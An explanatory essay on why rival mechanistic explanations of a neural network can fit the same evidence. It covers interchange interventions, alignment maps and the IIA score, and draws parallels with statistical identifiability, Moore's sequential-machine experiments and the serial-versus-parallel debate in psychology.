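# When rival mechanistic explanations of a neural network cannot be told apart

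## What a mechanistic explanation of a network claims

A mechanistic explanation of a neural network is a claim about which algorithm the network runs and which of its internal states carry the algorithm's intermediate values. The field that looks for such explanations, mechanistic interpretability, exists because training adjusts a network's numerical weights automatically, so the network learns to perform a task without anyone having decided how it does so. A researcher can print every weight and every intermediate number in a language model and still not know how it computes a word.

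Sometimes two contradictory explanations of a network both fit all the available evidence, including evidence from experiments that alter the network's internal states. To understand how this can happen, we need to know what a mechanistic explanation claims and how researchers test it.

### Networks and algorithms as causal models

A network is a chain of functions. The first takes the input, each later one takes the output of the one before, and the last gives a probability for each possible answer. The numbers passed between functions are called activations. Because the network is software, a researcher can stop the chain at any layer, read the activations, replace them and let the rest of the computation run. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) ask the reader to imagine having such access to a living brain. Researchers already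 have it with artificial networks, and only computing power limits what they can do with it.

A mechanistic explanation pairs the network with a high-level algorithm, which is a small causal model with a few named variables, the values each can take, and a rule for computing each variable from the ones before it. In the hierarchical equality task, for example, the input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if both pairs contain matching objects or neither does. So (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, and (A, B, C, C) is false. The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables, one for whether the first pair matches and one for whether the second does, and a final rule that compares them. To intervene on this algorithm, we can set the second variable to "match", whatever the objects are, and work out the new answer by hand.

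Like the algorithm, the network is a causal model, but it has far more variables and its rules mean nothing to a human reader. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) builds its theory on this similarity. It places the algorithm at what the neuroscientist David Marr called the algorithmic level, between the low-level machinery and the record of inputs and outputs. An explanation then consists of the algorithm and the parts of the network that carry it out. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) calls these the "what" and the "where".

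### Finding the circuit first

Researchers can start from either part. Some look for the "where" first by searching for a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that produces the behaviour by itself, and then try to interpret its pieces. Others write down a candidate algorithm and search the activations for its variables. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) has a separate track for each approach.

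*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known circuit. It studies GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards, on a task called indirect object identification. The model reads a sentence that starts with "John and Mary went to the store" and breaks off after "John gave the drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, it gave the right name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time. A three-step algorithm can do this task: find the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

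To find the components responsible, the team relied partly on ablation, which means disabling a component and measuring the effect on the output. Wang and colleagues did this by replacing the component's output with its average over sentences of the same form with three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name is repeated but keeps the information that a name is in that position. They chose this over the cruder method of setting the output to zero because zero is an arbitrary value, later layers may depend on the component's usual average, and zeroing gave noisy results.

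"Interpretability in the Wild" worked backwards from the output to identify a circuit of 26 attention heads, the components that move information between word positions. One group of heads detects the repeated name, a second steers later heads away from it, and a third copies the remaining name to the output. When the outputs of all other heads were replaced with their averages, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's margin between the right name and the wrong one.

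The explanation also predicts that repeating both names should confuse the model, because the model is supposed to discard repeated names. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned Mary a second time, before John hands anything over, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with less than 1% normally. This is decent evidence for the explanation, though they concede that someone could have found the weakness without knowing the circuit.

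In the same study, disabling all the main name-copying heads at once reduced the margin by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. Ablation shows what the rest of the network does when a part is missing, which can differ from what the part does when it is present. A circuit may also reproduce the model's outputs while leaving out the model's backup components.

The task has since become one of the most studied in the field. Mueller and colleagues included it in their benchmark, and a 2025 community contest used it again (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*).

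### Swapping one internal state for another

The algorithm-first approach needs a test that compares the network with the algorithm variable by variable. The standard test is the interchange intervention, also known as activation patching. The researcher runs the network on one input, the base, and replaces part of its internal state with the state that a second input, the source, produces at the same place. The network produces each inserted value on some input, which Mueller and colleagues count as an advantage over adding noise or inserting constants. However, the combination of old and new values may be one that no single input would produce.

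Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example small enough to do by hand. Their network receives two inputs, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and computes whether both are true. It has two hidden units:

$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2$$

It answers "true" when $h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$ is above zero, and it gets all four possible inputs right. The proposed algorithm stores the first input in a variable $V_1$ and the second in $V_2$, then returns "true" if both are true. Suppose the hypothesis is that $h_1$ carries $V_1$ and $h_2$ carries $V_2$. One test of it goes like this:

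1. Run the base (false, true). The hidden units take the values −0.34 and 0.94, the total is −1.20, and the answer is "false".
2. Run the source (true, true) and note the value of the first hidden unit, 0.60.
3. Make the swap in the algorithm. $V_1$ is now true, from the source, and $V_2$ is still true, from the base, so the algorithm predicts "true".
4. Make the swap in the network. Write 0.60 into the first unit, leave 0.94 in the second, and finish the computation. The total is −0.26, and the answer is "false".

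The prediction fails, so the hypothesis is wrong, even though the network and the algorithm agree on every ordinary input.

Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. $V_1$ has sixteen pairs of base and source, and only the pair above fails, so IIA is 15/16, or about 94%. A researcher who tried only a few pairs could easily have missed the failure.

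When matching interventions have matching effects without exception, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Write $N$ for the network, $A$ for the algorithm and $\tau$ for the translation from activations to values of the algorithm's variables. The condition is that for every input $x$ and every intervention that sets some internal state $I$ to a value $i$,

$$\tau\big(N_{I \leftarrow i}(x)\big) = A_{\tau(I \leftarrow i)}\big(\tau(x)\big).$$

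The condition is that intervening on the network and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm. Networks trained on complicated tasks rarely meet it fully, so researchers use IIA to report how closely a network does.

### Learning the right coordinates

The network does implement the algorithm, but each variable is spread across both hidden units. Its hidden layer is the input rotated by 20 degrees. If the researcher rotates the activations back by 20 degrees, the first coordinate equals the first input and the second coordinate equals the second. Making the same swap in these coordinates and then reapplying the 20-degree rotation gives a total of 0.08, so the network now outputs "true", as predicted. The predictions are correct for all sixteen pairs.

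A function that re-expresses activations in this way is called an alignment map. It has to be invertible, because after the swap the researcher must convert the result back into the network's own activations so that the computation can finish.

In a layer with hundreds of units, nobody can guess the rotation, so distributed alignment search, the method for which Geiger and Wu's team built the example, learns it. For each training example, it runs the network on a base and a source and rotates both sets of activations. It replaces the base's coordinates for a variable with the source's, rotates back and completes the base run. It then compares the output with the algorithm's prediction. Gradient descent, the step-by-step error reduction also used to train networks, adjusts the rotation to shrink the difference, while the network and the algorithm stay fixed.

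The team tried this on a small network they had trained on hierarchical equality. In the first layer, the learned rotation reached an IIA of 100% for the algorithm with two match variables, while a search over groups of individual units reached at most 60%. They also tested an algorithm that stores only the identity of the first object and makes all the comparisons in the last step. In principle it solves the task equally well, but its IIA stayed near 50%, which is chance. These scores were measured on the data used to fit the rotation, so the 100% may be somewhat too high. The second algorithm's result is stronger evidence, because its score stayed near chance even on the data used for fitting.

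The choice of a rotation rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network stores each piece of information along a direction or in a flat subspace of its activation space. An early sign came from word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" is roughly "man" minus "woman", as though one direction stood for gender. If the hypothesis holds for an algorithm's variables, a rotation is enough to align them with separate coordinates.

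How far the linear representation hypothesis holds is unsettled. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version, on which all features are linear, from a weak one, on which some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, for example. The weak version is hard to refute. Whether a representation appears linear also depends on which features the researcher looks for. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear classifiers reading the activations distinguished black pieces from white ones only 62–75% of the time, but distinguished "my piece" from "your piece" 99% of the time. The survey concludes that a claim of linearity has a definite meaning only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*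 (2026) describes the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses.

Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet found a variable of an algorithm that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly. Later that year, Arad and colleagues reported sizeable gains on the benchmark's causal-variable track from methods that include non-linear maps. Those gains might reflect non-linear storage, but a more flexible map tends to score higher anyway. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the map is unrestricted.

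### When two explanations are rivals

Many explanations differ without conflicting. "The program castled to protect its king" and "the program searched eight moves ahead and took the highest-scoring line" can both be true of a chess program, since one gives the purpose of the move and the other gives the procedure that chose it. Explanations can also differ in detail without conflicting. Geiger and Wu's team also tested an algorithm for hierarchical equality that names only the variable for whether the first pair matches, and its IIA reached 99%. This result doesn't count against the two-variable algorithm, because the one-variable version is the same algorithm with one step left unnamed.

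Two explanations are rivals if they concern the same behaviour at the same level of detail and cannot both be true. According to Méloux and colleagues, they can conflict by positing different algorithms or by placing the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Explanations that differ only in location do not always conflict, because a network may contain two working copies of a mechanism. An account that names one copy is then incomplete, but it is false only if it includes the claim that nothing else in the network performs the same function.

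The paper on distributed alignment search considers two rival explanations of the same result. Geiger and colleagues studied the language model BERT, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". In the ninth layer they found a subspace that behaved exactly like a yes-or-no variable for whether the first word entails the second, with an IIA of 100%. The network might already have computed the relation by that layer, or the subspace might only hold the two words, which later layers compare. Swapping the whole subspace cannot decide between these explanations, because it transfers both words and therefore the relation between them. So the team looked inside the subspace for a smaller part that held the identity of a single word. They found one, with an IIA of 97–98%, and concluded that the network was storing the words.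 The same check on the equality network gave an IIA at chance, so the claim that the equality network stores the relation itself was not ruled out.

In that case, a finer test existed and someone thought to run it. A perfect score on the first test had not been enough, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) accordingly treats causal abstraction as necessary but not sufficient for a valid interpretation. Méloux and colleagues found that even very small networks can have many incompatible explanations that all pass. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that anyone who claims a network runs one particular algorithm needs evidence that singles out that algorithm. If two rivals score equally well on every intervention tried so far, researchers may not yet have found the test that separates them, or no such test may exist.

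## Identifiability, equivalence and mimicry

Statisticians have a name for the case in which no test exists. They call a model unidentifiable if some of its unknowns would stay open however much data a given experiment produced. Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *Think before you fit*, give the standard definition. A model has an unknown parameter $\theta$, or several, and each value of $\theta$ implies a probability distribution $P_\theta$ over the data that the experiment could yield. The model is identifiable if different values always imply different distributions:

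$$\theta_1 \neq \theta_2 \;\Rightarrow\; P_{\theta_1} \neq P_{\theta_2}.$$

One of their examples is the curve $\theta_1 e^{\theta_2 x + \theta_3}$. We can rewrite it as $(\theta_1 e^{\theta_3})\,e^{\theta_2 x}$, so measurements of the curve determine the product $\theta_1 e^{\theta_3}$ but not its two factors separately. If we double $\theta_1$ and subtract $\ln 2$ (about 0.69) from $\theta_3$, the curve stays the same.

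Sometimes only a few candidates fit the data. For example, the sum $e^{-\theta_1 t} + e^{-\theta_2 t}$ describes two substances decaying at different rates. Good data will determine that the rates are, say, 2 and 5, but not which one is $\theta_1$, because swapping the two parameters leaves the sum unchanged. That matters if $\theta_1$ is supposed to be the rate for a particular substance.

A parameter can also be hard to identify because there is too little data. For example, a quantity equal to $1 + 1/\theta$ is 1.010 when $\theta$ is 100 and 1.005 when $\theta$ is 200. An instrument with an error of a few hundredths can't separate those values in one reading, but the average of enough readings can. Preston and colleagues call this a failure of practical identifiability, whereas the exponential curve's failure is structural. *Observability and Structural Identifiability of Nonlinear Biological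 Systems* (2018) explains that better data can fix a practical failure, but a structural one remains until the experimenter measures something new or changes the model.

A researcher studying a neural network already knows every weight and is trying to find the explanation. The experiments also have hardly any noise. Making the same swap on the same pair of inputs gives the same output every time, so repeating an experiment adds no information. When the researcher has too little data, it is because some inputs and interventions are untried.

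### Models that imitate one another

Identifiability concerns the unknowns inside one model. A separate question is whether we could tell from any data which of two model structures is right. In *Graph-based sufficient conditions for indistinguishability of linear compartmental models*, Bortner and Meshkat (2023) call two models indistinguishable if, for every choice of parameters in either one, some choice in the other gives the same observable behaviour.

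Bortner and Meshkat study models in which a substance, such as a drug, flows through a series of compartments. Suppose there are three in a row. The experimenter injects a dose into the first and measures the amount in the third, and part of the dose leaks out along the way. In one model, the first compartment passes its contents on at a rate of 0.3 per hour and leaks them at 0.1 per hour, and the second passes everything on at 0.5 per hour. In the other model, the first compartment passes everything on at 0.5 per hour, and the second passes its contents on at 0.3 per hour and leaks them at 0.1 per hour. The amount in the third compartment follows exactly the same curve in both models. Bortner and Meshkat prove that this holds for a chain of any length, so an experimenter who measures only the last compartment can't tell which of the earlier ones leaks.

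They also show that adding a second injection site distinguishes the two models. With the rates above, a dose injected into the second compartment all reaches the third if the leak is in the first, but a quarter of it is lost if the leak is in the second. The models are therefore indistinguishable only in experiments that inject at one end and measure at the other. *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* (2026) makes the same point about identifiability and lists applying a textbook verdict to a model with a different measurement scheme as a common mistake.

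A model can be both unidentifiable and indistinguishable from a rival. Decision field theory is a psychological account of deliberation in which a person updates their preferences step by step before choosing. It has one parameter for how fast earlier preferences fade from memory and another, called sensitivity, for how much the options compete. Szép, van Cranenburgh and Chorus (2022), in *Decision Field Theory*, examined what researchers can learn about these parameters from people's final choices alone. They found that when sensitivity is high, the model is unidentifiable and also indistinguishable from a version with no memory decay. A researcher who fits the model to such choices could therefore report memory decay where there is none.

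Imitation can also run in one direction only. Psychologists call it mimicry when one model can reproduce another's predictions although it posits a different process, and serial and parallel models of mental processing are their classic case. *Algebraic Tools for the Analysis of State Space Models* (2016) gives a minimal example of one-sided imitation with the equations

$$y'' + a_1 y = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad y'' + b_1 y' + b_2 y = 0.$$

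With positive coefficients, the first equation describes a spring that bounces forever, and the second adds friction. Setting $b_1$ to zero turns the second into the first, but no value of $a_1$ gives the first equation friction. If the bouncing dies down, the frictionless model is wrong. If it doesn't, both models fit, and we can favour the frictionless one only if we have a reason to prefer the less flexible model.

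### Moore's sealed machines

In his 1956 paper *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines*, Edward F. Moore worked out what experiments can reveal about a simple computer. A sequential machine is always in one of a finite number of states. Its output depends on its current state, and each input symbol moves it to a new state according to a fixed rule. The experimenter can feed in symbols and watch the outputs but can't look inside the machine.

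Two states of a machine are indistinguishable if every input sequence produces the same outputs from both. If a machine has $r$ states and no two are indistinguishable, then any two of them produce different outputs on some sequence of $r-1$ symbols, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Automata, experiments with*. Some machines have a pair of states that no shorter sequence can separate.

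One of Moore's machines has four states and accepts the symbols 0 and 1:

| State | Output | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Any two of these states can be told apart with at most one input. State 4 can be identified without any input, because it is the only state with output 1. An input of 0 separates states 1 and 2. From state 1 the machine moves to state 4 and the output changes to 1, while from state 2 it moves to state 1 and the output stays at 0. An input of 0 also separates states 2 and 3, and an input of 1 separates states 1 and 3.

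Yet no single experiment can always determine which state the machine started in. The experimenter has to begin with either 0 or 1. If the first symbol is 0, states 1 and 3 both lead to state 4 with identical outputs so far, and the machine behaves the same way from then on, so later inputs can't distinguish them. If the first symbol is 1, states 1 and 2 can't be distinguished for the same reason, because both lead to state 3.

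A second copy of the machine, in the same starting state, solves the problem. Feeding 0 to one copy and 1 to the other gives two results that together identify all four states. Resetting the machine to its starting state between inputs would also work. Researchers can do this with neural networks, since they can run a network from scratch as often as they like without one run affecting the next.

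Another of Moore's theorems applies even when the experimenter has unlimited copies of the machine. For any machine and any finite set of experiments on it, there is a different machine that would have given the same results, although some further experiment would distinguish the two. *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (2012) interprets this as a limit on reverse engineering. The transitions observed so far might be all that the machine has, or they might belong to a larger machine with states that no experiment has reached. This argument assumes that the number of states is unknown. Similarly, an explanation of a language model might hold on every prompt tried but fail on some other kind of prompt.

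Even unlimited experiments of Moore's kind reveal only behaviour. Calude, Calude and Khoussainov (1996), in *Deterministic Automata*, present two ten-state machines that can each reproduce all the outputs of the other, yet neither machine's states can be mapped to the other's so that the outputs and transitions both match. They also prove that merging a machine's indistinguishable states gives the smallest machine with the same behaviour, and that this smallest machine is unique apart from the names of its states. The experimenter can therefore work out the smallest machine that would behave like the one in the box, but not whether the box contains that machine or a bigger one.

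### A ladder of equivalence

Interpretability researchers can look inside the network, which allows more experiments, but they still face the same kind of limit. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) put hypotheses in the same equivalence class if the available interactions with the network cannot distinguish them. A quantity is identifiable up to that class if it has the same value under every hypothesis in the class and different values in other classes. In the exponential curve above, $\theta_1 e^{\theta_3}$ is such a quantity, but $\theta_1$ is not.

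They illustrate why the available interactions matter with two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up reveal no difference, but a magnet does.

Two explanations of a network can be equivalent in four increasingly demanding ways:

1. They predict the same outputs on the inputs tried.
2. They predict the same outputs on all inputs.
3. They also predict the same results under the interventions tried.
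4. They predict the same results under all permitted interventions.

Two sorting programs that use different methods reach the second rung because both turn every list into the same sorted list. The two accounts of BERT's ninth layer, that it held two words or that it held the relation between them, reached the third rung because they agreed when Geiger and Wu's team swapped the whole subspace. They did not reach the fourth, because swapping one part of the subspace distinguished them.

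The fourth rung, interventional equivalence, is defined only relative to a set of permitted interventions. The definition has to specify which parts of the network the researcher may change, which values they may insert, and which inputs may serve as base or source. A researcher who may only swap in values from other runs can run fewer experiments than one who may write arbitrary numbers into a layer. Allowing more interventions can end an equivalence, as the second injection site did. It can also produce internal states that the network never reaches by itself, which makes it less clear how the results apply to normal operation.

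Joshi and colleagues think that published claims often go beyond what the evidence supports. Their example is a language model that refuses some requests. If a researcher can predict refusals from a layer's activations, the information is present in that layer, but the model may not use it. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the layer affects refusal under the conditions tested. Neither result shows that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, because that would require ruling out every rival explanation.

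*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* addresses an easier question, whether two networks run the same algorithm, without trying to identify that algorithm. It treats two interpretations as equivalent if the networks that could implement them are equivalent, and tests for this by measuring how similar the networks' internal representations are. Knowing that two networks run the same algorithm would let a researcher apply findings about one to the other, but wouldn't help them choose between two rival explanations of both.

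### Two ways to compute XOR

Two hypotheses can agree on every input and disagree under intervention, yet both pass a badly chosen set of interventions. In a small example of this, the task is to compute the exclusive or (XOR) of two inputs $a$ and $b$, each 0 or 1. The correct answer is 1 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise.

Algorithm A checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1:

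$$u = a \text{ OR } b, \qquad v = \text{NOT}(a \text{ AND } b), \qquad \text{output} = u \text{ AND } v.$$

Algorithm B looks separately for the two cases in which the answer is 1:

$$p = a \text{ AND NOT } b, \qquad q = b \text{ AND NOT } a, \qquad \text{output} = p \text{ OR } q.$$

The variables take these values:

| Input $ab$ | $u$ | $v$ | $p$ | $q$ | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
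| 00 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a network computes XOR, and two researchers disagree about one site, perhaps a single unit. One says the network runs A and the site carries $u$, while the other says it runs B and the site carries $p$. They agree to test the two claims with interchange interventions at that site.

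Under A, the output should then be the source's $u$ AND the base's $v$. Under B, it should be the source's $p$ OR the base's $q$. If the base is 00 and the source is 01, then under A the swap changes $u$ from 0 to 1 while $v$ stays at 1, so the network should output 1. Under B, $p$ is 0 on both inputs and $q$ is 0 on the base, so the network should still output 0.

There are sixteen pairs. Each cell below gives A's prediction followed by B's, in bold where they differ:

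| Base | Source 00 | Source 01 | Source 10 | Source 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0, 0 | **1, 0** | 1, 1 | **1, 0** |
| 01 | **0, 1** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 10 | 0, 0 | **1, 0** | 1, 1 | **1, 0** |
| 11 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | **0, 1** | 0, 0 |

The two hypotheses predict different results for six pairs and the same results for ten. Testing any of the six will refute at least one of the hypotheses.

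If the researchers instead draw every base and source from 00 and 10, the two hypotheses make the same prediction on all four pairs. On those inputs $b$ is always 0, so $u$ and $p$ both equal $a$, while $v$ is always 1 and $q$ is always 0. Using only 01 and 11 doesn't distinguish the hypotheses either. With $b$ fixed at 1, $u$ is always 1 and $p$ is always 0, so the swap changes nothing under either hypothesis. The researchers need pairs in which $b$ varies too.

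Both hypotheses might also be wrong. Suppose the site holds only $a$, another site holds $b$, and a later layer computes XOR from the two. On the pairs drawn from 00 and 10, this network does what A and B predict, so both get a perfect score. On all sixteen pairs, each gets nine right. These low scores show that something is wrong with both hypotheses. Someone who looked only at the tie might have concluded that they were equivalent.

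### How far apart two scores can be

The example illustrates a general limit on what interchange-intervention accuracy can show. Write $N(x,s)$ for the network's output after the swap with base $x$ and source $s$, and $A(x,s)$ and $B(x,s)$ for the two predictions. Let $T$ be the set of test pairs. A's score is then

$$\text{IIA}_A = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{(x,s)\in T} \mathbf{1}\big[N(x,s) = A(x,s)\big],$$

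where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. B's score has the same form. In the definition that Méloux and colleagues use, $T$ contains every possible pair of inputs. For a language model this is out of the question, so researchers take a sample.

Subtract one score from the other. On a pair where the predictions agree, the hypotheses are both right or both wrong, and the pair contributes nothing to the difference. On a pair where they disagree, the contribution is at most $1/|T|$ in either direction. If $d$ is the share of test pairs on which the predictions differ, then

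$$\big|\text{IIA}_A - \text{IIA}_B\big| \le d.$$

In the XOR example, $d$ is 6/16, or 37.5%. A network that implements A, with $u$ at the site, reaches this limit, because A scores 100% and B scores 62.5%. If the test pairs come only from 00 and 10, $d$ is zero, and A and B score the same on every network.

Computing $d$ requires only the two algorithms and the list of test pairs, so a researcher can do it before running any experiments on the network. The value of $d$ affects how one should interpret a small gap between two hypotheses' scores. Suppose one hypothesis scores 99% and its rival 98%. If they disagree on half of the test pairs, they did almost equally well on the disputed pairs. If they disagree on only 1%, the first was right on every disputed pair and the second on none. Reporting the scores on the disputed pairs alone would be more informative.

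A second inequality follows from the same reasoning. On a disputed pair at most one hypothesis can be right, so

$$\text{IIA}_A + \text{IIA}_B \le 2 - d.$$

If two rival hypotheses both score 95%, they disagree on at most 10% of the test pairs. High scores for two incompatible hypotheses are therefore a sign that few of the test pairs distinguish them.

### When each hypothesis has its own map

Both inequalities assume that the researcher tests the two hypotheses with the same swap, so that $N(x,s)$ is the same output in both scores. This is usually false when the alignment map is learned, because the algorithm under test supplies the map's training targets, as in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025). A and B therefore get different maps, which lead to different interventions on the network and to two outputs, $N_A(x,s)$ and $N_B(x,s)$, for the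 same pair of inputs.

Now one hypothesis can be right and the other wrong on a pair even when they make the same prediction. In the earlier AND network example, the score was 15/16 for the raw hidden unit and 16/16 after the rotation. The algorithm and its predictions were the same both times, so $d$ was zero even though the scores differed by 1/16.

To repair the first inequality, let $e$ be the share of test pairs on which the two interventions lead the network to different outputs. Only a pair that counts towards $d$ or towards $e$ can contribute to the gap, so

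$$\big|\text{IIA}_A - \text{IIA}_B\big| \le d + e.$$

For the AND network, $e$ is 1/16, which accounts for the whole gap. Unlike $d$, $e$ depends on the network and on how training the maps turned out, so nobody can calculate it in advance.

The second inequality also fails, which is the more serious loss. A and B disagree on six of the sixteen XOR pairs, but with separate maps they could both score 100%. An answer of 1 after A's swap doesn't contradict an answer of 0 after B's swap, because the two swaps are different interventions on the network. How easily this can happen depends on how flexible the maps are. The theorem by Sutter and colleagues shows that, under fairly mild assumptions, unrestricted maps can make any algorithm fit.

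A researcher can restore both inequalities by scoring both hypotheses through the same map. But a map trained for A favours A, so a low score for B may mean only that B's variables lie along other directions.

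## Serial and parallel processing: the same problem in psychology

Psychologists once argued over whether the mind processes several items one at a time (serial processing) or all at once (parallel processing). An experiment by Saul Sternberg in the 1960s seemed to have answered the question, but no amount of the usual data could separate the two explanations. Researchers eventually found experiments that were better at telling the two apart.

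### Sternberg's straight line

Sternberg (1966), in *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory*, showed students a list of one to six different digits, for 1.2 seconds each. After a two-second delay and a warning signal, a test digit appeared. The student pulled one lever if the digit had been in the list and another if it hadn't. The eight students whose data he reported pulled the wrong lever on only 1.3% of trials, so the informative measurement was their response time.

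On average, each extra digit in the list added 38 milliseconds to the response time. The fitted line runs from about 435 milliseconds for one digit to about 625 for six, and it accounts for 99.4% of the variation in the averages. Sternberg inferred that people compare the test digit with the memorised digits one after another, at 38 milliseconds per comparison. Extended to an empty list, the line gives 397 milliseconds, which he attributed to everything that doesn't depend on the list's length, such as recognising the test digit and pulling the lever.

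He also used the slope to work out when the search stops. A search that ends as soon as it finds a match needs, on average, only $(s+1)/2$ comparisons for a digit that is in a list of $s$ digits, but all $s$ comparisons for a digit that isn't. The line for "yes" answers should therefore be half as steep as the line for "no" answers. For lists of two to six digits the slopes were almost the same, so Sternberg concluded that the search is exhaustive, meaning it always runs to the end of the list. He admitted that this looks wasteful, but if checking for a match is slow and interrupts the search, one check at the end could be quicker than a check after every comparison.

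Sternberg considered a parallel process in which all the comparisons start together and the person answers when the slowest one ends. Longer lists would then take longer, because the slowest of six comparisons is usually slower than the slowest of two, but each added item would add less time. If comparison times follow an exponential distribution, the averages for one to six items are 1, 1.50, 1.83, 2.08, 2.28 and 2.45 times the average for a single comparison. Statisticians had already derived an upper bound on this growth for any distribution. Sternberg's response times rose faster than the bound, so he ruled out parallel comparisons whose times are independent of each other.

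### The same line from a parallel process

The bound applies only if each comparison runs at the same speed however long the list is, which psychologists call unlimited capacity. If the mind has a limited capacity to divide among the items, each comparison slows down as the list grows, and a parallel process can produce Sternberg's line exactly.

The simplest way to show this uses exponential times. An exponential process has the same chance of finishing in the next instant however long it has been running. If its rate is $v$, it takes $1/v$ on average. Suppose that the comparisons share a total rate $V$ equally, so that each of $n$ items starts with a rate of $V/n$. The chances of finishing add up, so the wait for the first comparison to finish averages $1/V$. The remaining items then divide the whole of $V$ among themselves, and the wait for the next one also averages $1/V$. After $n$ such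 waits, the average total is

$$\frac{n}{V}.$$

This is a straight line. Setting $1/V$ to 37.9 milliseconds gives Sternberg's slope, even though every comparison begins at the same moment.

A parallel model doesn't have to reallocate capacity when one comparison finishes. With two items, each comparison could run throughout at three-quarters of the rate it would have alone, and the last to finish would still take, on average, exactly twice as long as a single comparison.

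Several researchers published limited-capacity models of this kind around 1970. Townsend, who took part in this work, writes in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing* (1990) that a rising straight line primarily shows that capacity is limited, and that the limit could come from a serial, parallel or hybrid process. A flat line is more informative because it favours parallel processing. A serial process could produce a flat line only by speeding up each comparison in proportion to the number of items, which few people would find plausible.

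Townsend, Yang and Burns (2011), in *Experimental Discrimination of the World's Simplest and Most Antipodal Models*, call serial and parallel models "shockingly hard to tell apart". They blame part of the confusion on researchers often mixing up the choice between serial and parallel with three other properties of a process: its capacity, its stopping rule, and whether the time spent on one item depends on the time spent on another. Sternberg's slope is evidence about capacity and the stopping rule, but he also read it as evidence about whether processing is serial or parallel.

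### An exact equivalence for two items

The straight line describes only average response times. Townsend showed in the early 1970s that even the full distribution of response times may not be enough to tell the two explanations apart.

Take two items processed in parallel, with exponential times at rates $v_1$ and $v_2$ that don't affect each other. The probability that neither has finished by time $t$ is

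$$e^{-v_1 t}\,e^{-v_2 t} = e^{-(v_1+v_2)t},$$

so the wait for the first completion is also exponential, with rate $v_1+v_2$. The item that finishes first is item 1 with probability $v_1/(v_1+v_2)$, whether the first completion comes early or late. The other item then continues at its own rate, and the time it has already spent makes no difference to how much longer it needs.

A serial process can reproduce all of this. It processes item 1 first with probability $v_1/(v_1+v_2)$ and otherwise processes item 2 first. Its first stage has rate $v_1+v_2$ whichever item comes first, and its second stage has the rate of the remaining item.

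To see that the match is exact, write $a$ for the time of the first completion and $b$ for the further time until the second. When item 1 finishes first, the parallel model gives the probability density on the left, which we can rearrange into the one on the right:

$$v_1e^{-v_1a}\cdot v_2e^{-v_2(a+b)} \;=\; \frac{v_1}{v_1+v_2}\cdot(v_1+v_2)e^{-(v_1+v_2)a}\cdot v_2e^{-v_2b}.$$

The right-hand side is the serial model. Its three factors are the probability of taking item 1 first, the density of the first stage and the density of the second. Swapping the labels gives the case where item 2 finishes first.

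With $v_1=2$ and $v_2=1$, the parallel items take $1/2$ and $1$ on average, and the faster of the two takes $1/3$. The two times always add up to the faster plus the slower, so the slower one averages

$$\frac12+1-\frac13=\frac76.$$

The serial process spends $1/3$ on its first stage. With probability $2/3$ it has then dealt with item 1 and needs an average of $1$ for item 2. With probability $1/3$ it has dealt with item 2 and needs $1/2$ for item 1. The total is

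$$\frac13+\frac23\cdot1+\frac13\cdot\frac12=\frac76.$$

Even an experimenter who could record when each item finished, and which item it was, would get the same data from the serial and the parallel process. The two processes are still physically different. Townsend points out that a parallel machine made of gears or neurons doesn't become serial just because the same equations describe its finishing times and a serial machine's.

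A serial model can copy the parallel one, but the reverse is not always possible, just as the spring with friction can imitate a frictionless one but not the other way round. In the parallel model, the time to the first completion has the same distribution whichever item finishes first. This need not hold in a serial model. Suppose a serial model starts with each item half the time, and item 1 takes $1/2$ on average and item 2 takes $1$, regardless of order. The first completion then tends to come sooner when item 1 goes first. No parallel model with exponential times can reproduce this, even if the remaining item may change speed after the first completion. Such a model can copy a serial one with exponential stages only if either item may go first and the first stage has the same rate for both.

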